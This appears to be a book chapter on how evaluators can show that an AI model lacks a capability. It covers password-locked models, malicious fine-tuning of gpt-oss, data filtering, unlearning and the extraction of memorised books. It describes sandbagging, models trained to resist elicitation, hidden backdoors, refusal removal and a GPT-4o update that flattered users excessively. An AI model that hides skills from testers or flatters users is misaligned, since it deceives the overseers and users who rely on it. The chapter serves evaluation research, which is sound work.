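This answers the charge that companies always read their results in their own favour. But their reasoning is still missing when they conclude that a capability is absent, and the need for secrecy only partly justifies leaving it out. A company could state when it set each threshold, how much it thinks better elicitation might raise a score, and what result would have changed its conclusion, without giving an attacker anything useful.

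## Password-locked models: testing the tests on a hidden skill

Doctors measure how often a medical test misses a disease by trying it on patients known to have it. A positive control for a capability test works the same way, but it requires a model that has the skill and doesn't normally show it. Researchers can use such models to check whether fine-tuning brings out a skill even when the model is sandbagging, as Goemans and colleagues expected.

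Researchers know of only a few models that came to hide a skill by accident, such as some that gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore built models with hidden skills on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

### How the lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill, for example by including a French dictionary for a translation task. The experiments therefore test whether evaluators can find a skill already in the model, not what tools or documents could add.

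To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on two sets of answers to the same kind of problem. The model learned to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The researchers can use the password to measure the skill directly, so they know how strong it is. The evaluators have to recover the skill without the password.

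The researchers did this for four main tasks, always scoring the model on problems they had kept out of training.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Skill recovered by fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Nearly all |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B Math | Nearly all |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Much of it, but well short of the full skill |
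| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Nearly all, but only with a few hundred demonstrations |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the skill. MMLU took many more demonstrations, probably because a multiple-choice answer is only one letter. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each subject had its own password.

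Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they saw. This is a problem for tests of very capable models, because people may be unable to write demonstrations as good as the model's own best work. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

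If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In one version, the researchers had the model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a small model, Pythia-1B, that almost never solved a problem. A model locked to produce random text recovered nothing, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Redwood Research's earlier post *Password-locked models* describes a similar failure with small models locked on sums of seven to ten single-digit numbers. Reinforcement learning barely raised their accuracy in any of four runs, though longer training might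 have worked.

The 2024 experiments give no useful recovery rate for prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, so success with prompting would have shown little. The locked models did badly on MMLU even though the prompt included one question with its correct answer, but the researchers had trained them to do badly on exactly that prompt.

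In a talk on the results, *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Krasheninnikov (2024) treated them as moderate evidence against successful sandbagging where good demonstrations exist, and as weaker evidence where testers can only judge the answers.

### Newer models and harder locks

Later researchers have repeated the fine-tuning test on more models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on school science questions. The largest had 32 billion parameters, several times as many as the models of 2024. They measured recovery as a share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance:

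r = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap, averaged over several runs of each model. A value above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Adding random noise to the weights, which other researchers had proposed to disrupt sandbagging, recovered at most 3%. Le and colleagues' method, which sets a few internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly, did about as well as fine-tuning. But it needs a few examples of honest answers, which may be hard to get from a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

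They then tried a lock designed to resist elicitation. With the password, the model still scored within four percentage points of its original accuracy, so the skill was intact. Without the password, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. On another research group's model with this kind of lock, the new method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer the model favoured. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

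Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* that fine-tuning is not always the best method. On two password-locked Mistral models, five worked examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning gave 28% and 18%. They also compared methods on four newer models that had no lock but were told to underperform. The table gives these models' accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning in the table trains only a small set of added weights.

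| Model | Told to underperform | With five examples in the prompt | With noise in the weights | After light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 41% | 74% |

The 2024 finding that fine-tuning usually brings back a hidden skill therefore holds for most of these newer models, but the best method depends on the model and on how someone made it underperform. Examples in the prompt lowered Mistral-24B's score but produced Qwen3-32B's best result in the table. Adding noise helped three of these four models but almost none of Le and colleagues' locked models. A tester who doesn't know why a model is weak should try several methods and use the highest score.

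Reinforcement learning can also still fail to restore hidden skills. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that successfully resisted it. None of these trials included a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

### From a recovery rate to a detection probability

A test detects a dangerous skill if it raises the model's score above the danger threshold, so the probability of detection depends on that threshold as well as on the recovery rate. Suppose a locked model scores 20%, would score 80% with its password, and counts as dangerous above 60%. Elicitation then has to recover more than two-thirds of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. A method that reliably recovers half of the gap would raise the score to 50% every time, so it would never detect the skill.

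Fine-tuning passed this two-thirds mark, on average, for all eleven of Le and colleagues' ordinary locked models. Its detection probability could still be below 100%, because eleven successes are also fairly likely at a somewhat lower rate. If d is the detection probability, the chance of eleven successes in eleven independent trials is d¹¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives d = 0.05^(1/11), or about 0.76, so the trials support a detection probability of at least 76% at 95% confidence.

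Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a skill, and fine-tuning finds nothing. With d = 0.76, the formula for an empty search lowers that probability to about 9%. If the developer had taken the eleven successes to mean that fine-tuning always finds the skill, and so used d = 1, the probability would have been zero.

Even 76% is probably too high, because the same team locked all eleven models in a similar way. If the correlation between trials is only 0.1, the correction Kaur uses for related prompts reduces the eleven trials to the equivalent of 5.5 independent ones. The lower limit then falls to 58%, and the probability of a hidden skill after a search finds nothing rises to about 15%. Fine-tuning never reached the two-thirds mark on the harder lock, so if a hidden skill would be locked that way, the developer's suspicion should stay at about 30%.

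More trials would help. Supporting a detection probability of at least 95% takes 59 independent trials without a miss, and supporting 99% takes 299. Building that many locked models would be expensive, and they would add confidence only if they differed in how they hid the skill.

Researchers can also count detections directly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) scored each technique by how often an AI auditor using it worked out the secret another model was keeping. Giving the auditor the same kind of information from a version of the model that had never learned the secret did not help, which shows that the auditor's success depended on information from the secret-keeping model and not on lucky guesses.

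### Are locked skills like naturally hidden ones?

The main objection to these trials is that a skill someone locked on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one a model leaves unused for some other reason. If so, a detection rate measured on locked models may be wrong for the models developers release.

In a post about their experiments, Roger and Greenblatt gave several reasons to think that locked skills are easier to recover than skills a model hides in pursuit of its own goals. A locked model has seen many good answers during training, while a model that sandbags may have to work out for itself what a good answer looks like. It might also influence what it learns from the testers' fine-tuning, so that a skill returned on one task but stayed hidden on others. However, more capable models usually learn from fewer examples. Roger and Greenblatt thought it likely that 100 ideal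 demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on a narrow task, even for a scheming model.

The researchers are less confident about models that aren't hiding anything and simply haven't had the right prompt. Good answers are easy to elicit from a password-locked model because the researchers trained it to give them. An ordinary model may have the knowledge for a task without having been trained to use it, and may need many more demonstrations. The 2024 results are therefore less reassuring for a developer worried about accidentally underestimating a model than for one worried about sandbagging.

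Some experiments come closer to natural conditions. Fine-tuning might add only a thin layer of behaviour that further fine-tuning can easily remove, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models that were locked from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still showed the skill after a fairly small number of demonstrations. Le and colleagues dropped the password and used rewards to teach models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. Their method recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when they fitted it to that kind of sandbagging, but almost nothing when they fitted it to models instructed to underperform and then applied it to password-locked ones.

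Making a test model can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the model has kept its general abilities, because they can learn little from a damaged model about capable models trained in the ordinary way.

The best reply to the objection is that locked models are more useful for rejecting a test than for approving one. If a method cannot recover a skill from a locked model, a sufficiently capable model could probably hide the same skill from it. *Password-locked models* makes this argument and concedes that a method's success on locked models probably doesn't show that a capable model couldn't hide the skill from it. A method that recovers every locked skill has passed a necessary check, but its success rate applies only to the kinds of hiding that the researchers tried. A developer could fairly cite that rate to support a claim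 that a model lacks a skill, with a margin for other kinds of hiding. The claim would still be better supported than one based on a method never tried on a model known to have a hidden skill.

Some skills may be hidden too well for any such check to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. The developer may also be the one hiding the skill. Roger and Greenblatt think a company that wanted to hide its model's abilities could probably rig the fine-tuning too, so good recovery rates on locked models offer little protection against a dishonest company.

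Most of these trials also overstate how well testers would do in practice, because the testers know there is a skill to find. *Password-locked models* suggests occasionally giving evaluation teams a locked model to see whether they estimate its ability correctly, which would test their judgement as well as their methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a blind exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones. Training on one correct demonstration nevertheless restored the sandbagging models' full performance, and sometimes improved the benign models too. A claim that a model lacks a capability doesn't require telling the two apart, because the danger depends on how high the model scores after training, not on why it scored low before.

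## gpt-oss: training a model to do its worst before release

When anyone can download a model's weights, attackers can fine-tune it too, not just testers. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

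Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of what an attacker could do, because people have often removed a model's refusals by further training. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When they wrote the paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b over three million times a month.

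### Building the most capable attacker's version

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised using a web browser and answered questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers built extra training data for that task. The cybersecurity version trained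 on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and the researchers kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They did no such training for AI self-improvement because they thought the model was too far from OpenAI's High level for the training to matter.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had already judged below High. The o3 comparison helps show whether gpt-oss is dangerous, and the open-weight comparison shows whether releasing it gives attackers anything new. The table covers OpenAI's four main biology tests.

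| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Above the experts' score of about 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong individual expert (63%), but not above the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
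| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Below | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

On the long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. Testers could have missed this ability if they hadn't fine-tuned the model. SecureBio also ran four tests of its own, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

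In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports tests of the final release, shows that the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its ordinary training. They also trained the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and had it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points.

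An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted this formula for the share of challenges a model solves at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1−p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate per attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. The reassuring cybersecurity result therefore applies better to attacks on live systems than to searches of open-source code.

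### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review its methods. OpenAI says it did not ask them to repeat the work because adversarial fine-tuning takes so many resources. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they called urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used but that were not online, and updated an old virology test. It also reported refusals separately from other failures and tried stronger agent software in the cybersecurity tests. It declined to apply that software to every test because it expected little further gain.

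METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers five of the six done and the other, a request for clear criteria for the High level, only partly done. Those criteria matter because OpenAI's case relies on o3 being below High, and o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so a flaw in that test would be a flaw in the main evidence that o3 fell short of the experts. OpenAI had found that an earlier version overestimated models' performance, and it corrected the test and reran every model.

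One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test measured the same weakness. TroubleshootingBench then gave some independent support, since o3 fell short of the experts there too. When METR asked again about the criteria, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. So although fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, readers can't check whether o3 itself was below High.

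The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve what METR published about the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. The reviewers probably made the study more likely to detect a capability the model had, but OpenAI still chose how to search and which improvements to make.

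### A stronger claim, but a relative and dated one

A developer that tests a model only with prompts has to argue that nobody will find a better prompt. Fine-tuning often recovers skills that prompting misses, as it did in the experiments with password-locked models, and a serious attacker would fine-tune the downloaded weights. Because OpenAI did its own malicious fine-tuning, it has to argue instead that nobody with the imagined attacker's resources will train gpt-oss much better than OpenAI's experts did, which is easier to believe, especially for attackers in 2025.

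It is still an assumption. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their agent software was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. The claim is also limited by the budget assumed for the attacker. The study doesn't cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which other people could then develop further.

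Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that gpt-oss may add a little to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but doesn't advance them significantly. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of its competitors, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which is a safer error than understating it. The hardest result to dismiss is on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models even before this fine-tuning.

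The comparison also went out of date while the researchers were making it. They first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released, and OpenAI found that they competed with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had finished before those two models came out, the same gpt-oss scores would have supported a weaker conclusion.

By October 2026, the field had changed again. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes Meta's new Muse Spark Open as clearly the strongest American open-weight model, and mentions Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among its Chinese competitors. As other models improve, gpt-oss adds less to what attackers already have, so the relative claim becomes more likely to hold. But the claim that nobody can fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level becomes less certain, because training methods improve and the weights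 remain available. A developer releasing a new model can't rely on the 2025 comparison for either claim.

Relative claims also have a problem that better testing cannot fix, because small increases add up across releases. If every developer may release a model that scores up to three points above the best open-weight model available, then after ten such releases attackers could have a model 30 points better, even though no single release added much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. That requires a fixed threshold, and OpenAI did not publish its own.

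Worst-case fine-tuning has since become a standard recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes an attacker could make, such as editing weights directly, merging models or using one model to train another, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate that case rigorously. A study like OpenAI's can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the version OpenAI built, but concluding that it is no worse still depends on judgement.

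### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In the same month as the gpt-oss release, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published an experiment on this, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They filtered the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to remove biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon.

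They started with 24,453 scientific documents on such topics and had a language model extract key terms from them. Their stronger filter then deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a second program reread the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained one on unfiltered data for comparison.

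To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. The original test is a poor measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So the researchers kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. They also used 1,076 questions in a format where the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

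The unfiltered model is a positive control because it has the same design and amount of training but has learned the material. OpenAI had no equivalent for gpt-oss because it did not run the study on a model known to have the High capability in question.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models twice through the documents they had used to build the filter. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a forbidden topic. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

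The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data is the more serious obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Showing that a model's weights lack some knowledge therefore doesn't show that the model can't use that knowledge when given it. An attacker might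 supply the missing facts by connecting such a model to a search engine, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could also search without the model.

Filtering strengthens the case for absence because it gives a reason, which a better search cannot, to expect the knowledge to be missing before anyone tests the model. In the password-locked models example, fine-tuning that failed to find the capability lowered the probability that it was present from 30% to about 9%. If filtering has already reduced the starting probability to 5%, the same result lowers it to about 1%.

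But a developer can't assume that a filter worked. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. Its researchers expected o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had not had its biology data halved, to do better in biology, but the two models did about equally well. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer filters the data, and complain that model cards often omit how much was removed. In the studies they reviewed, filtering had lasting effects when it removed a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removed a narrow topic or offensive language. They also doubt that filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

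Work from 2026 suggests that filtering may become more useful as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for harmful knowledge, by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did and harmed other abilities less. For their largest models, it slowed learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that also trains the model against learning medical text during pretraining. In small models, this made the knowledge harder to add later, and it worked best combined with filtering. Applying the method only to medical tokens did less harm to the models' general knowledge of biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore.

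### Why unlearning is weaker evidence

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a model again whenever they want it to lack particular knowledge. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that trains a finished model to lose that knowledge. Afterwards the model fails questions on the topic, but it would also fail them if the knowledge were still in the weights and the model had only learned not to use it.

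Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They fine-tuned models that had unlearned a set of facts on some of those facts, then asked about others from the set that could not be inferred from the fine-tuning data. For information learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. A model that had originally answered 80% of the questions correctly would return to about 70%. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied the answers, most of them must have remained in the weights.

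Testing a model only with prompts can miss knowledge that further training would bring back. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Yi-6B scored 78.90 on the material to be unlearned and 0.00 after unlearning. Hostile prompts raised the score only to 0.03, but further training raised it to 78.21.

A model that recovers knowledge after further training may have learned it again rather than kept it all along. The best check is to give the same training to a model that never saw the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the content as its ideal, because harmless training data should not bring the content back in such a model. Unlearned models tend to fail that standard, recovering forgotten content even when the new data doesn't include it.

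Newer methods have not solved the problem. On one benchmark, *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that an AI judge rated well above seven others, but a single pass of training on the forgotten material still partly reversed the unlearning. Some of that reversal could be ordinary relearning, since the training data contained the answers. Deeb and Roger's test is less open to this objection, and a developer who claims that unlearning has removed something from a model's weights should at least be able to pass it.

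## Books and lyrics inside model weights

In many copyright cases, the parties dispute whether a model contains a particular text. A novelist says that the model holds a copy of her book, and the developer says that it holds only statistical patterns. The weights are a very long list of numbers, so nobody can settle this by searching them for a sentence. The usual test is extraction, or prompting the model to reproduce the text. If the model produces a long and distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, the weights must store that passage in some form. If it doesn't, the weights may still store the text, as can happen after unlearning.

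### The chance that a passage comes out

Researchers typically give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Most studies allow one attempt with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can miss memorised text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions in the continuation, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the original text. But many commercial systems choose tokens partly at random, according to their probabilities. Under a common setting for this, Pythia would produce the exact passage in 16.2% of attempts.

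As with repeated capability tests, if a passage appears with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1−p)^n. With p = 0.001, that is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000, so a tester who makes only 100 attempts will usually miss the passage.

Anyone who has the weights can avoid this problem by calculating p. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester feeds in the real text and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with 1,000 actual attempts at each of 250 passages, and the results matched. Even a small p can be a sign of memorisation, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 in only 0.5% of attempts.

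Calculating p removes sampling uncertainty, which is a large advantage over most capability tests, but the result applies only to one prompt and one exact wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B produces one passage exactly in 14.3% of attempts and two slightly different versions in 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of getting one of the three is 35.8%. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy is zero while the chance of a near copy is over 85%, so a test that looked only for exact copies would miss them.

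Near copies are hard to count because there are so many. Replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives over a trillion versions. Cooper and colleagues follow only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close to the original. On Wikipedia text, including near copies raised the share of passages they could extract from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Their method gives a lower bound, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the passage.

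### One book at a time

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of individual books. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

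For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half from the first, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall in at least one second half whose probability was above a chosen level. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

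| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

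All three models were trained on Books3, so the differences between them come from their size and how their developers trained them, as well as from the data. For *The Alchemist*, coverage at the study's minimum probability of 0.1% was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, but about 4% and 6% in similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised so much of Harry Potter that Cooper and colleagues got it to generate nearly the whole novel from a fragment of the first line. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

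Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole of Books3. Developers accused of infringement cite low averages like this as evidence that memorisation is a rare fault. But the average would be the same whether the model had memorised six books in every thousand completely and nothing else, or 0.6% of every book, so an author can't tell from it whether the model memorised their whole book. Nor does the Harry Potter result help Kadrey, whose novel the same model has barely memorised. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each book needs its own test.

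To check that they were not mistaking lucky guesses for memory, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the 0.1% minimum. They also tested Books3 titles on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It completed only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably seen elsewhere.

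These checks guard against false alarms, but a claim that a model has not kept a text needs protection against misses, which the study shows can be large. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer who had tested only the short prompts could have accurately reported that the model did not reproduce most of the novel.

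The 0.1% minimum also misses a great deal of memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a threshold based on comparison. They paired each of four Books3 titles with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training. The model can't have memorised the newer book, so that book's most predictable passage shows how high the probability can get without memorisation. The researchers first had to remove old quotations from the newer books. The prequel to *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen.

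For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the share of the text that the model had memorised was 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates' *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of this text would never appear in practice. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract. If testers made 100,000 attempts at every passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, they would reliably get exact copies of 12.3% of the book, or about 18% of the text the model had memorised from it.

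The claim that users cannot get a book out of a model is therefore much easier to support than the claim that the model does not contain it. Cooper and colleagues suggest calling a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, comes closest to showing no memorisation. Only one of its passages scored above the threshold, and the rest looked like text the model had never seen. Cooper and colleagues still warn that a score below the threshold is no evidence against memorisation, because another prompt might reveal more. Their test limits the rate of false positives but does not estimate how often it misses memorised text. A developer could partly address this by running the same test on a book the model is known to have memorised, such as Harry Potter, and by trying longer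 prompts and near copies. If the test detected the memorised book but scored the disputed one like an unseen book throughout, that would be real evidence that the model had not memorised the disputed book.

Cooper is an author of all these extraction studies, including the one by Hayes and colleagues, so this evidence comes from one network of researchers. The 2025 study is easy for others to check because its code and its results for each of the 200 books are public.

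### What a refusal hides

Outsiders can't calculate p for most commercial models because the companies keep the weights, and often the probabilities, private. Outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers, and the product may refuse to answer or filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models this way in August and September 2025. The developers have since replaced those models. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows.

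| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
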